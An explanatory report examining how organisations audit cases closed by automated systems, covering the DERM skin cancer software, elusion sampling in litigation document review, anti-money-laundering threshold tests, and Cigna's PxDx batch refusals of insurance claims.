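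### Removing the second read in stages

NHS England advises hospitals to consider starting with a second read and to drop it once they are confident in how they are using DERM. NICE suggests a second read for an agreed number of cases but does not propose a number.

A trial period of this kind can reveal blurred photographs, poor internet connections or staff who submit unsuitable lesions, but it provides little information about sensitivity. At the evaluation's rate of one cancer per 300 proposed discharges, a hospital that checked 600 would expect to find two, but could easily find none or four by chance. A hospital therefore has to rely on the national figures for how many cancers DERM misses.

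One hospital in East Anglia waited much longer before its dermatologists stopped second reads of benign lesions in September 2024. It had used DERM since October 2021 and entered almost 9,000 cases. A clinician there told NICE that they knew of four missed cancers, and that the hospital examined each miss in detail and discussed the results with the company every quarter. Nearly all of that experience came from years when a dermatologist still checked the discharges. In March 2025, Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust announced that it too was identifying benign lesions without a review by the dermatology team (*Chelsea and Westminster Hospital leads the way with world-first autonomous AI technology*, 2025).

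The other conditions apply throughout the three years. Patients must give informed consent, and they can choose to wait for a dermatologist instead of letting DERM decide alone. Hospitals and Skin Analytics must monitor DERM's accuracy, and the company must confirm to NICE every year that it is collecting the agreed evidence. If it does not, NICE may withdraw the guidance.

NICE wants separate data for DERM with and without a clinician's review. It also asks for cases in which DERM and current practice disagree, such as a cancer that DERM identified and dermatologists missed. The reverse case, a cancer that DERM classified as benign, matters more for safety, but hospitals that have dropped the second read would struggle to find it. They could have dermatologists read an audit sample of the discharged photographs. This would take about 300 photographs per cancer found, far less reading than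 the equivalent check on mammograms.

### Keeping a reader for darker skin

For patients with black or brown skin, a clinician must still review the images that DERM labels benign. Skin cancer is rare in these patients, so there is little evidence on how well DERM detects it. No one in DERM-003 had black skin, and only 1% of the people in DERM-005 did.

Skin Analytics told NICE that DERM had assessed 1,981 lesions on darker skin and caught all 27 cancers. This is encouraging, but 27 cancers are too few to rule out a true miss rate of about one in ten. The company warned that excluding these patients from DERM could deepen existing inequalities. By its figures, 67% of white patients with melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma are diagnosed through the urgent pathway, compared with 49% of Black patients, and the rest are diagnosed through slower routes.

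The final rule addresses that objection because it keeps these patients on the DERM pathway and adds a clinician's review. It also requires little extra work. According to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, they make up about 2% to 4% of patients, and the company's platform can send them to a clinician automatically.

Eligibility for the extra review depends on the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types by how it reacts to the sun. NICE describes the evidence as coming mainly from types 1 to 3, but the extra review covers only types 5 and 6. People with type 4 skin are in neither group, and NHS England says DERM may discharge them on its own. Clinical experts wanted researchers to measure skin colour with a spectrophotometer, but few clinics have one.

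### Objections and replies

The lay members of NICE's committee preferred a face-to-face examination and worried about missed cancers, especially if no clinician checked the result. They also thought people might not trust the software's result and would go back to their family doctor, which would undo some of the saving.

NHS England replied that the health service should not let "sometimes incorrect perceptions from laypersons" determine which technologies it offers. It added that at one trust using DERM without review, 99.95% of patients had consented. But those patients were choosing between DERM and a waiting list, so their consent does not show that they would prefer software to a dermatologist. In the independent evaluation, 85% of surveyed patients rated the service good or very good and 13% were uncomfortable with it. The evaluators told NICE that these patients had generally been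 informed that a dermatologist would also look at their images, so they were rating a service that included human review.

The British Association of Dermatologists said that removing the second read needed "substantially more evidence", including on what missed diagnoses would cost the NHS. Other clinicians replied that dermatologists miss cancers too. One, whose hospital had put more than 12,000 patients through DERM, listed six cancers that DERM had missed since April 2022. The same clinician knew of 18 cancers that pathways without AI had missed or delayed in the previous eight months alone. The comparison is informal, and the clinician did not say how many patients were on those other pathways, but it is a fair reminder that care without DERM also misses cancers.

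NHS England and the company argue that the time DERM saves will go to patients on the routine lists, where they say a third or more of the dangerous skin cancers turn up. NICE's clinical experts doubted that the routine lists would benefit, because many of the people DERM discharges from the urgent pathway may join them. DERM recognises only a few benign conditions, whereas a dermatologist might have diagnosed the problem and advised on treatment at the first appointment. Another clinician thought that many of the patients DERM discharges should never have been referred, and that training family doctors might be cheaper.

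NICE's draft guidance had recommended DERM for research only. After objections, a panel ruled that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for early assessments, which requires it to weigh patients' experiences, likely benefits and ways of reducing risk. The panel decided that the committee would have recommended DERM for use while the evidence was collected if it had followed the framework, and NICE changed the guidance accordingly.

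### The 2026 rollout

The South East expansion covers a region of 9 million people. Skin Analytics (2026) expects DERM to discharge up to a third of urgent referrals there and free 13,500 consultant hours a year. The company says DERM has assessed more than 250,000 patients, found more than 25,000 cancers and "correctly rules out skin cancer 99.5% of the time". If that percentage describes the patients DERM clears, about 1 in 200 of them has skin cancer, though dermatologists would have missed some of those cases too.

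*Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, a poster by Skin Analytics staff, reports sensitivities between 94.6% and 98.1% for different types of cancerous and precancerous lesion. The company's *NHS England South East roll out AI skin cancer checks* (2026) lists a September 2026 study by Chelsea and Westminster under a headline about 62% more dermatologist capacity. That figure, like the Arkansas dispatchers' 56%, measures only the work saved.

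In June Skin Analytics launched DERM Zero, which works with an ordinary smartphone and no dermoscope, so that pharmacies and family doctors can use it. The company says it gives reassurance without a second review by a clinician. NICE assessed DERM only for patients a doctor had already referred, using images taken through a dermoscope. The British Association of Dermatologists had warned against assuming that evidence from hospitals would hold in primary care.

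NICE reviewed its guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged, but it no longer treats a comparison of DERM's accuracy with that of dermatologists reading photographs as essential evidence for its next decision. According to the update note in NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies*, the comparison now only "further supports" that decision. NICE could therefore approve DERM for routine use when the three years end in 2028 without a direct answer to its committee's question about equivalence.

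## Litigation documents and the sampling of what was set aside

Lawyers in large American lawsuits often check a random sample of the documents their software has set aside, whereas the police forces and hospitals described so far rarely sampled the cases theirs had closed. During discovery, each side must hand over the documents the other has asked for, and a company may hold millions of emails and files. Many lawyers use technology-assisted review (TAR), in which they label some documents as relevant or irrelevant and a classifier learns from the labels to score the rest. The lawyers read the documents above a cut-off and leave the others unread. In a variant called continuous active learning, the software rescores the collection as the lawyers work, and they read from the highest score down until relevant documents become rare, so the threshold is the point where they stop.

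Lawyers have two reasons to test the documents they left unread. Under Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer must sign a statement that the response is complete and correct to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. The opposing party also wants any missing documents and can complain to a judge, whereas a fraud victim whose report goes unread cannot.

*Order Adopting Special Discovery Magistrate's Report* (Laster and Emory, 2025) describes how an untested search failed in a Delaware trade secrets case. LiquiFi, a company in the case, picked its own keywords, read more than 12,000 documents and handed over 332. It also sampled documents from an earlier six-month period, reported that under 1% were relevant, and declined to search that period. New lawyers then combined targeted searches with TAR and found 8,267 relevant documents, so the first search had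 found less than 4% of the relevant documents. Keywords caused that failure, but a classifier can fail in the same way. Emory, the magistrate who oversaw the second search, concluded that nobody would have known about the failure without sampling.

### The elusion test

Lawyers call the closed set the "null set" and its false omission rate "elusion". They estimate elusion by having people read a random sample of the null set and calculating the share of documents that are relevant. Checking a document is easier than checking a closed assault case in Kent, because the document usually contains most of what a reader needs to judge it.

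The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (2018) required sampling of the documents that a keyword search had left out. The case concerned the price of Acthar, a drug for infants with a rare seizure disorder. The parties had agreed to search by keyword, but the manufacturer argued that sampling the remaining documents would be expensive. The judge replied that the manufacturer had offered no evidence of the cost, and that sampling was a normal part of technology-assisted review and suited keyword searches just as well.

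Suppose a company's lawyers find 30,000 relevant documents and leave 900,000 unread. They estimate from a sample that elusion, the share of unread documents that are relevant, is 1%. They therefore rightly set aside about 99% of the unread documents but missed about 9,000 relevant ones. Their recall, the share of all relevant documents they found, is 30,000 out of 39,000, or about 77%, and their miss rate is about 23%.

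A limit on elusion alone can therefore be as easy to meet as the 99% target proposed for skin cancer software. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the parties in a California case, *James v. Cerebras*, agreed to sample the documents that AI had excluded and expected elusion of no more than 3%. With 900,000 unread documents, that limit would allow 27,000 misses and a recall of 53%. Only about 2.5% to 3% of the documents in the LiquiFi collection were relevant, so a party could have met the limit by excluding every document.

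Robert Illman, the magistrate judge who signed the Cerebras order, had dealt with the choice of measure two years earlier in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*. The law firm Sidley reports that the two sides disagreed over whether to measure recall or elusion, and whether to sample at 98% confidence with a margin of 2 points or at 95% with a margin of 5. The first requires a sample of about 3,400 documents and the second 385. Illman told the parties to disclose how they had chosen their sampling figures and what their recall was across the whole process, which is more useful than elusion to the side waiting for documents.

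The customary sample has about 2,400 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on the number 2,399, which comes from a textbook formula for 95% confidence and a margin of two points:

1.96² × 0.25 / 0.02² ≈ 2,401

A finite collection needs a slightly smaller sample. The 0.25 assumes the worst case, in which half the documents are relevant, so the margin is narrower when elusion is near 1%. But the margin applies to elusion, and a small error in elusion produces a large error in recall. If 24 of 2,400 sampled documents are relevant, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.64% and 1.48%. The lawyers would then have missed between 5,800 and 13,300 documents, and recall would be between 69% and 84%. If four of 385 sampled documents are relevant, recall could plausibly be between 56% and 92%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*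 (2021) warns that samples of either size may expose a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

### When the sample contains no misses

Sometimes the reviewers find nothing relevant in the sample, and it is tempting to conclude that nothing was missed. If a share p of the closed set consists of misses, the chance that n randomly chosen cases contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

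(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Doctors know this as the rule of three. The usual reference is Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*, which *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) also cites.

For the lawyers with 30,000 relevant documents and 900,000 unread ones, a clean sample would mean the following.

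| Documents sampled, none relevant | Elusion could be as high as | Documents missed | Recall could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 9,000 | 77% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 1,800 | 94% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 97% |

So 300 clean documents do not even rule out the loss of 9,000. The bound on the rate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the closed set, so the same 300 documents would be reassuring for a closed set of 2,000 but provide little assurance for one of 900,000.

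The housing office in the opening section closed 6,880 complaints, including 20 of its 200 deserving ones. An audit sample of 300 closures would contain none of those 20 about 41% of the time. The manager could then conclude only that the office had probably missed no more than about 69 deserving complaints, so the miss rate could be as high as 28%. A sample of 300 closed mammograms would contain no cancer about 85% of the time at the rate found in Córdoba.

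An organisation can estimate the number of missed documents more precisely, without reading more, by sampling more heavily where it expects them to be. This is a form of stratified sampling, in which the sampler divides the closed set into bands and draws from each separately. Suppose 8,000 of the 9,000 missed documents are among the 100,000 that scored just below the cut-off, and the other 1,000 are scattered through the remaining 800,000. A simple random sample of 2,400 estimates the total missed to within about 3,600 documents either way. Reading 1,200 from each band narrows that margin to about 2,200. A simple random sample would need about 6,300 documents to match that precision.

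The analyst has to weight each band by its size. The two samples together would contain about 97 relevant documents, or 4% of those read, which is four times the true elusion because the richer band supplied half the sample. Sampling only near the cut-off would also be a mistake. A classifier can give a very low score to a relevant document, such as a message in which the people involved used a private nickname for the product, and reading documents near the threshold would not find it. The rule of three also applies to each band. If all 1,200 documents from the lower band were irrelevant, that band could still contain 2,000 relevant ones.

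### The chicken producers' protocol

In January 2018, Jeffrey Gilbert, a magistrate judge in Illinois, issued one of the most detailed court orders on this kind of testing, in an antitrust case about chicken prices. *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (Gilbert, 2018) required each party to test its review once it believed it had found substantially all the relevant documents. Maura Grossman, a specialist in technology-assisted review (TAR), signed the order as special master, an expert the court appoints to handle such disputes.

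A party that used TAR had to draw random samples of 500 documents that the review had identified as relevant, 500 that a person had read and judged irrelevant, and 2,000 that TAR had excluded from reading. It then mixed the 3,000 documents, and a lawyer familiar with the case judged each one without knowing which sample it came from or what anyone had decided about it before. This matters because a reviewer who knows that the software has rejected a document may be inclined to agree, as the German radiologists may have been with mammograms tagged normal.

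The lawyers then scaled up each sample to estimate recall. Here is the calculation with invented numbers.

| Group | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as relevant | 40,000 | 500 | 375 | 30,000 |
| Read and judged irrelevant | 60,000 | 500 | 10 | 1,200 |
| Never read | 900,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 9,000 |

Recall is 30,000 / (30,000 + 1,200 + 9,000), or about 75%. An elusion test of the unread documents alone would have left out the 1,200 relevant documents that human reviewers misjudged. A party that used no software faced the same test, with 2,500 of the 3,000 sampled documents drawn from those its reviewers had rejected. Most organisations examine their staff's decisions less closely than their software's, so they cannot tell whether staff or software misses more relevant material.

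The order described recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review but set no pass mark. A review could be inadequate with higher recall or adequate with lower recall, depending on what it had missed. The opponent received a table of all 3,000 judgements and a copy of every relevant, non-privileged document that the sample had uncovered. If those documents were new and important rather than duplicates, the review had to continue and the party might have to repeat the test. If the two sides could not agree, Grossman would decide.

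In the example, the sample contains 30 relevant documents that the review missed. The party hands those over, but about 10,000 others remain set aside until someone resumes the search. Similarly, a manager in a hospital or a housing office can use an audit sample to estimate how many people's cases the threshold wrongly closed, but the audit helps only the few people in the sample.

The protocol also could not detect some losses because it covered only the documents that remained after filtering by keyword and other methods. It rested on the assumption that this filtering had been adequate. Gilbert separately addressed part of this problem by letting each side name a limited number of employees whose email the other side should not filter by keyword before using TAR.

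### Disagreements about what is relevant

Each relevant document in the unread sample stands for 450 others in the example, so a few judgements can change the result noticeably. If the expert decided that five of the 20 were irrelevant after all, estimated recall would rise from 75% to 79%. Wrongly marking irrelevant documents as relevant can have a larger effect, because almost all the unread documents are irrelevant. If the expert made that mistake with just 1% of the irrelevant documents in the sample, she would add about 20 to the count and double the estimated number of relevant documents left unread.

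This problem arose in the litigation over earplugs that 3M sold to the American military, where the parties sampled the unread documents but could not agree on how many in the sample were relevant. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Pretrial Order No. 44* (2020) adopted their compromise, which was to stop arguing about the estimate and look for more documents. 3M would train a second model, partly on 900 documents drawn at random from the 250,000 that had scored highest below the old cut-off. The plaintiffs could read those documents, whereas the chicken protocol gave the opponent no copies of documents the expert had judged irrelevant.

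3M's lawyers then had to read at least 5,000 documents in batches of 1,000, starting with the highest scores. They could stop after handing over 32,500 more documents, or when a batch contained fewer than 45 relevant ones, subject to a joint check of the next batch. By setting the threshold at 45, the parties agreed that finding one more relevant document justified reading about 22 documents, but no more. Few of the organisations in the earlier sections stated their trade-off so openly.

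Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, show how much reviewers can differ. They reanalysed a study by the law firm Redgrave that compared two tools on 45,004 documents from an opioid industry archive. The standard was an expert's reading of 1,000 random documents, 73 of them relevant. Redgrave reported that Relativity aiR, which uses a large language model, found 88% of the relevant documents, while an older machine-learning tool followed by human review found 64%.

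But junior contract lawyers had made the final decision on everything the older tool selected, and they rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant. The older process could therefore hardly have scored above 64%, however well its software worked. With the contract lawyers' decisions applied to both tools, aiR found 59.5% of the relevant documents. Without those decisions, aiR found 88% and the older tool 97%. The 97% overstates how well the older tool worked, because it had selected 76% of the whole collection, and a random selection of the same size would have caught about 76% of the relevant documents. Cormack and Grossman also have an interest in the result, because they developed a rival method that they found to be as effective as aiR.

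Human reviewers often disagree about which documents are relevant, regardless of which tool is better. The expert and the contract lawyers agreed on only 32% of the documents that either called relevant. In an earlier study, an archivist who judged the same documents twice agreed with himself on only 60% to 81%, depending on the category. The number of misses found in an audit sample therefore depends on who reads it.

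### Language models make the final decision

A tool like aiR needs no labelled examples. Lawyers describe what they want in ordinary language, and the model reads each document and recommends a category with its reasons. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, in June 2026, federal magistrate judge Laurel Beeler in California let LinkedIn use aiR to decide which of 204,444 documents were relevant, with people checking only samples from each category. Peck (2026), in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, calls this the first federal ruling to accept generative AI for final decisions on relevance. In 2012, as a magistrate judge, Peck wrote the first judicial opinion approving technology-assisted review (TAR).

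The plaintiffs did not object to the tool, but they wanted to see the results of the checks, including elusion estimates and error rates. Beeler refused. The parties' agreed protocol required them only to disclose that they were using TAR, and she held that a party who wants to investigate the other's search must first point to a specific deficiency in it. Without such a rule, parties could argue endlessly about searches. But ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* notes that only the side holding the documents can measure elusion. The other side has to look for indirect signs, such as a missing part of an email thread. If LiquiFi's opponent had been unable to show a deficiency, the 4% recall might never have been discovered.

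The ruling binds no other court. In *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026) call it reassuring, for now, for parties that have to hand over documents. Within a week of Beeler's order, the Cerebras parties agreed to disclose every prompt they gave the AI and the size of their validation sample. In Britain, the Competition Appeal Tribunal was more cautious in December 2025. ComplexDiscovery reports that the tribunal found AI-assisted review acceptable where it supplements human review under rigorous checks, but questioned whether such tools could handle the complexity of the case before it, *Gormsen v. Meta*.

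Some practitioners think the statistics carry too much weight. Cameron (2026), in *Legalweek's GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*, objected when the judge in a mock hearing accepted a language model's review because of its recall and precision (the share of selected documents that are relevant). Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, compared people and language models at choosing studies for a literature review. Two human workflows and two runs of GPT-5.4 each found 82% to 83% of the eligible studies, but the researchers advise against letting a model exclude studies on its own. They could count only eligible studies that someone had already selected for full reading, so the true recall may be lower for both the people and the model.

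### Below the line in banks

Banks test their thresholds in a similar way. Their anti-money-laundering software raises an alert when a transaction or pattern crosses a set limit. Staff investigate the alerts and report suspicious activity to the authorities. In below-the-line testing, they also investigate some transactions that fell short of the limit. If many of those are suspicious, the limit is too high.

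HKMA's *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), a report by Hong Kong's banking regulator, lists this among the methods banks commonly use to adjust their thresholds. Most of the banks it examined reviewed their systems every 12 to 24 months. One had added a machine-learning model as a second layer, which scores each alert and automatically dismisses the low-risk ones. Staff check a sample of the dismissed alerts, and the bank tracks the percentage that the model dismissed wrongly. That percentage helps the bank spot a change, but it can look small for the same reason that elusion does.

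U.S. Bank ran such tests, and the Department of Justice found that staff should have reported more than 25% of the below-threshold transactions they examined, and in some tests as many as 80%. The tests covered a limited number of transactions, so these rates cannot be applied to everything the bank left uninvestigated, but they were too high to ignore. In December 2009 the bank's anti-money-laundering officer warned that staff were "stretched dangerously thin" and that a regulator could easily argue that the tests called for more investigations, but the bank did not lower its thresholds.

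The bank also capped the number of alerts its software could generate, as FinCEN (2018), the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, found when it examined the years 2011 to 2014. As with Meta's 48-hour limit, how much work staff could handle determined which cases they saw. The bank's own tests had shown what it was missing, but the people who ran them could not make the bank hire more investigators. FinCEN later penalised a bank official, LaFontaine, whose subordinates and regulators had warned him that capping the alerts was dangerous.

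## Insurance claims refused in batches with a doctor's signature

No official had to sign off when Know Fraud left a victim's report unread. In many American states, however, a health insurer must have a company doctor review a claim before refusing it on medical grounds. Cigna, which insures or administers plans for about 18 million people, built a system that picked out claims to refuse, and a doctor then signed the refusals in batches. Officially, the system only advised the doctors, who made each decision, but former staff describe a process much closer to automatic closure.

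### Matching codes against a list

Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". When a clinic bills for a test, its claim includes one code for the test and another for the patient's condition. Cigna lists the conditions for which it considers each test medically necessary. If the patient's condition is on the list, the software pays the claim. Otherwise, it marks the claim for refusal and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to rule on claims.

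Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who led the work after joining Cigna in 2010, explained the motive to ProPublica, an American news organisation that investigated PxDx with The Capitol Forum in 2023. Usually a nurse screens a claim and a medical director reviews it, which former executives said could cost a few hundred dollars per refusal. Many tests cost no more than that, so Cigna paid for them. PxDx removed the expense of a proper review, which had been protecting patients from refusals.

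In 2014, for example, Cigna was paying every claim for an autonomic nervous system test that can reveal nerve damage from diabetes, without looking at the patients' files, according to a company presentation. Officials estimated that adding the test to PxDx would lead Cigna to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. They acknowledged that this would create a "negative customer experience", and Cigna added the test. If the former staff are right, Cigna then refused claims without anyone reading the files, just as it had previously paid them.

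### 300,000 refusals in two months

According to company records that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in all. One medical director refused 121,000 claims, another more than 80,000 and a third more than 63,000, so three people appear to have signed most of the total. The first of these doctors would have needed about 40 hours at the average speed, and about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work, at one minute per claim.

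A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "We literally click and submit," and said that refusing 50 claims took ten seconds. Muney said that no doctor or nurse reviewed the PxDx claims.

The counts come from a spreadsheet column headed "PxDx", which former Cigna doctors said recorded refusals. Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the counts. It has since called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions in a lawsuit, but it gave no figure of its own there.

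### Cigna's reply

Three days after patients sued in July 2023, Cigna (2023) published a statement describing PxDx as a way to pay clinicians faster for a small number of cheap procedures. In a longer account, Cigna puts the number at about 50, including chemical peels and vitamin D tests. The system checks claims only after treatment, so it cannot stop anyone from getting care. It pays 94% of the claims it checks automatically, and its refusals make up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims. A clinic can appeal a refused claim or resubmit it with a corrected code. Cigna also says clinics in its network should not pass the cost of a refused claim on to the patient.

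These percentages are compatible with ProPublica's count. If 300,000 refusals were 6% of the claims that PxDx checked, it checked about 5 million claims in those two months and paid 4.7 million of them. For the refusals to be under 1% of all claims, Cigna must have received more than 30 million in the same period, or at least ten a year for each person in its plans, which is plausible. But the 94% payment rate doesn't show whether anyone read the refused claims.

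Cigna also says that PxDx "does not involve algorithms". In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) repeated this denial but admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. Comparing codes with a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word, and so is the housing office's table of points. Cigna has a stronger case that PxDx is not artificial intelligence, but that makes no difference to a patient whose claim nobody read.

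Cigna compares PxDx with Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, which also refuses claims whose diagnosis codes do not fit its guidelines. ProPublica reports that Medicare blocks wrongly coded claims but does not reject them on medical grounds. The difference matters because a refusal on medical grounds triggers the states' requirement for a doctor.

### The lawsuit in California

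The patients who sued had employer health plans that promised a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because its doctors were the ones using PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that argument in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that Cigna could not reasonably read the promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". For the same reason, he found that the patients had described a violation of California's rule that only a clinician may refuse care as unnecessary. He added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

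A judge ruling at this stage has to assume that the patients' factual allegations are true, so Drozd made no finding on whether any doctor had spent 1.2 seconds on a claim.

Drozd also ruled for Cigna on several points. He dismissed the patients' claim for payment of the refused benefits and removed three of the six named patients from the rest of the case. A Cigna medical officer had sworn that every PxDx refusal produces its own letter, and those three had not received one. They included Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, so some other process had refused her ultrasound. Patients evidently find it hard to tell how an insurer reached its decision. Randall Rentsch, who remains in the case, says he learned of PxDx only from ProPublica's article.

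This is still the latest substantive ruling. One of the three remaining patients left the case in August 2026 under the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving only Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh, and only Dababneh still has a claim under California law. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, some chosen by technology-assisted review, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October the patients asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people. Both sides proposed giving Cigna until January 2027 to respond, and an earlier order set the trial for November 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

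Cigna opposes a class action partly because the reasons for refusal differed from claim to claim. That objection is weak if the doctors never looked at how the claims differed. Its other objection, that the harm varied, is stronger. Some patients paid the bill themselves, while others owed nothing because their clinic was in the network.

### Signs of nominal review

In nominal review, the records name a person as the decision-maker, but that person lacks the time or the information to reach a different decision. The section on the credit score ruling describes European law's own tests of human involvement. An outsider with access to an organisation's records can look for four signs of nominal review.

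| Sign | Former Cigna staff and internal records | Cigna |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 1.2 seconds on average | Disputes the figure |
| Override rate | No count | No count |
| Access to the file | Doctors saw no patient records | Doctors saw the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and "other basic information" |
| Authority to depart from the result | Doctors received monthly scorecards of the claims they had cleared | Doctors approved a refusal only if they agreed, and had no incentive to refuse |

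Time is the easiest to measure because the software usually records it. The German radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds even on mammograms that software had tagged as normal. An experienced doctor can spot some mistakes at a glance, so a short time doesn't prove that a review was nominal, but nobody can weigh a medical question in about a second.

The override rate is harder to interpret. If doctors never reject a proposed refusal, either the software makes no mistakes or the doctors are not catching them. Even if PxDx were right 99% of the time, the doctor who signed 121,000 refusals should have stopped about 1,200 of them. An insurer could test whether doctors catch mistakes by mixing valid claims into the proposed refusals and counting how many the doctors approve.

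The doctors' limited access to the file is the most revealing evidence here, because it counts against PxDx even on Cigna's own account. The software had already compared the procedure and the diagnosis with the coverage policy, and a doctor who sees little else will nearly always reach the same result, however long they spend. Former doctors told ProPublica that the claims lacked even the patient's sex and race.

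*A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) shows what a reviewer can find when she has more information about a case. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, handled requests that nurses had prepared. In one, for a newborn who needed an epilepsy evaluation, the nurse had listed the mother as the patient. Day corrected the mistake, which would almost certainly have led to a refusal. She says that her bosses cared more about speed than accuracy and warned her in 2020 that Cigna might fire her if she did not work faster.

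Her account also bears on authority, because a reviewer may be formally free to disagree but suffer for doing so. An extreme example appears in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth over nH Predict, software that estimates how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need by comparing the patient with about six million others. The UnitedHealth subsidiary that makes the software set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted days, and staff who missed the target risked discipline, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Under such a target, a low override rate would be no evidence that the predictions were good.

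### Software that may only approve

Many expensive treatments need the insurer's approval beforehand, which is called prior authorisation. Insurers increasingly let software approve straightforward requests and send the rest to clinicians. This design is usually safer for patients because a clinician reads any request that might be refused, and because mistaken approvals cost the insurer money, which gives it a reason to look for them. Automatic approval can still harm patients if the treatment is useless or risky, which is one reason insurers give for requiring prior authorisation.

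PxDx has the same basic design. It pays most claims automatically and sends the rest to a doctor. How much protection this gives depends entirely on what the doctor does with those claims.

Even when clinicians review requests carefully, the software still influences refusals by selecting which requests they review. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter says that the technology determines "which cases enter the denial risk pathway". Sutter works for Ensemble Health Partners, which handles billing for hospitals and clinics, so her clients have an interest in fewer refusals, but a simple calculation supports her point. Suppose that clinicians refuse a quarter of the requests they read, whoever the patient is. If the software sends them 10% of the requests from one group of patients and 30% from another, insurers will refuse 2.5% of the first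 group's requests and 7.5% of the second's, even though the software itself refuses none.

That gap may be justified if the second group's requests are weaker. To find out, an insurer could mix a random sample of the automatically approved requests into the clinicians' queue without labelling them. If clinicians refused many of those too, the software would be exempting some patients from scrutiny that others face. Sutter says physicians do not review such samples. She wants insurers to publish approval, refusal and reversal rates separately for requests the software approved and those it sent to clinicians. Clinics have to guess the software's criteria, which can change.

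In July 2026, UnitedHealth's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, told reporters that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care. TechTarget reports that Cigna and Aetna also maintain that they never use AI to deny claims or care. These statements may well be true, but Cigna could have said the same of PxDx in 2022, because it regards PxDx as simple sorting and a doctor signed every refusal.

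Insurers have also promised to ask for fewer approvals. Cigna (2026) reported in April that it had cut medical prior authorisations by about 15% and was supporting faster electronic approvals. Ensemble has automated radiology requests with one national insurer, which answers within an hour, and Sutter reports a 92% success rate. The federal government has begun testing AI for certain Medicare requests in six states, where critics object to the low approval rates.

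### Laws that require a clinician to refuse

The best-known state law is *California SB 1120* (2024), which its sponsors called the Physicians Make Decisions Act. It allows only a physician or other licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" to refuse a request as medically unnecessary. The rules apply to reviews before, during and after treatment, so they cover claims like those PxDx handled.

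That test predates SB 1120. An analysis by the California Assembly lists it as existing law, and Drozd applied it to refusals from before the bill. SB 1120 added rules for software. West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025) explains that insurers may still use AI but may not let it deny, delay or alter care that doctors consider necessary. In *Senate Bill (SB) 1120 (Becker) Health Care Coverage* (2024), the insurer Molina Healthcare similarly tells clinics that a competent provider must make any denial, delay or modification.

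Drozd's ruling suggests that a batch signature fails California's test if the patients prove what they allege, because the software would then have made the refusals. A literal reading could still allow the practice, since a licensed doctor formally issues each refusal and the quoted words don't require a minimum amount of time or reading. Drozd also held that the federal law on employers' benefit plans, which overrides many state laws, does not override California's, because the California law regulates insurance. Other courts may disagree on either point.

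Arizona's HB 2175 has applied since 1 July 2026 and, according to the Arizona House of Representatives, covers both claims and prior authorisation. An early draft, the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), would have banned using artificial intelligence to refuse care. The enacted version instead requires that, before an insurer refuses a claim as medically unnecessary, the medical director "individually review the denial", exercise "independent medical judgment" and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source.

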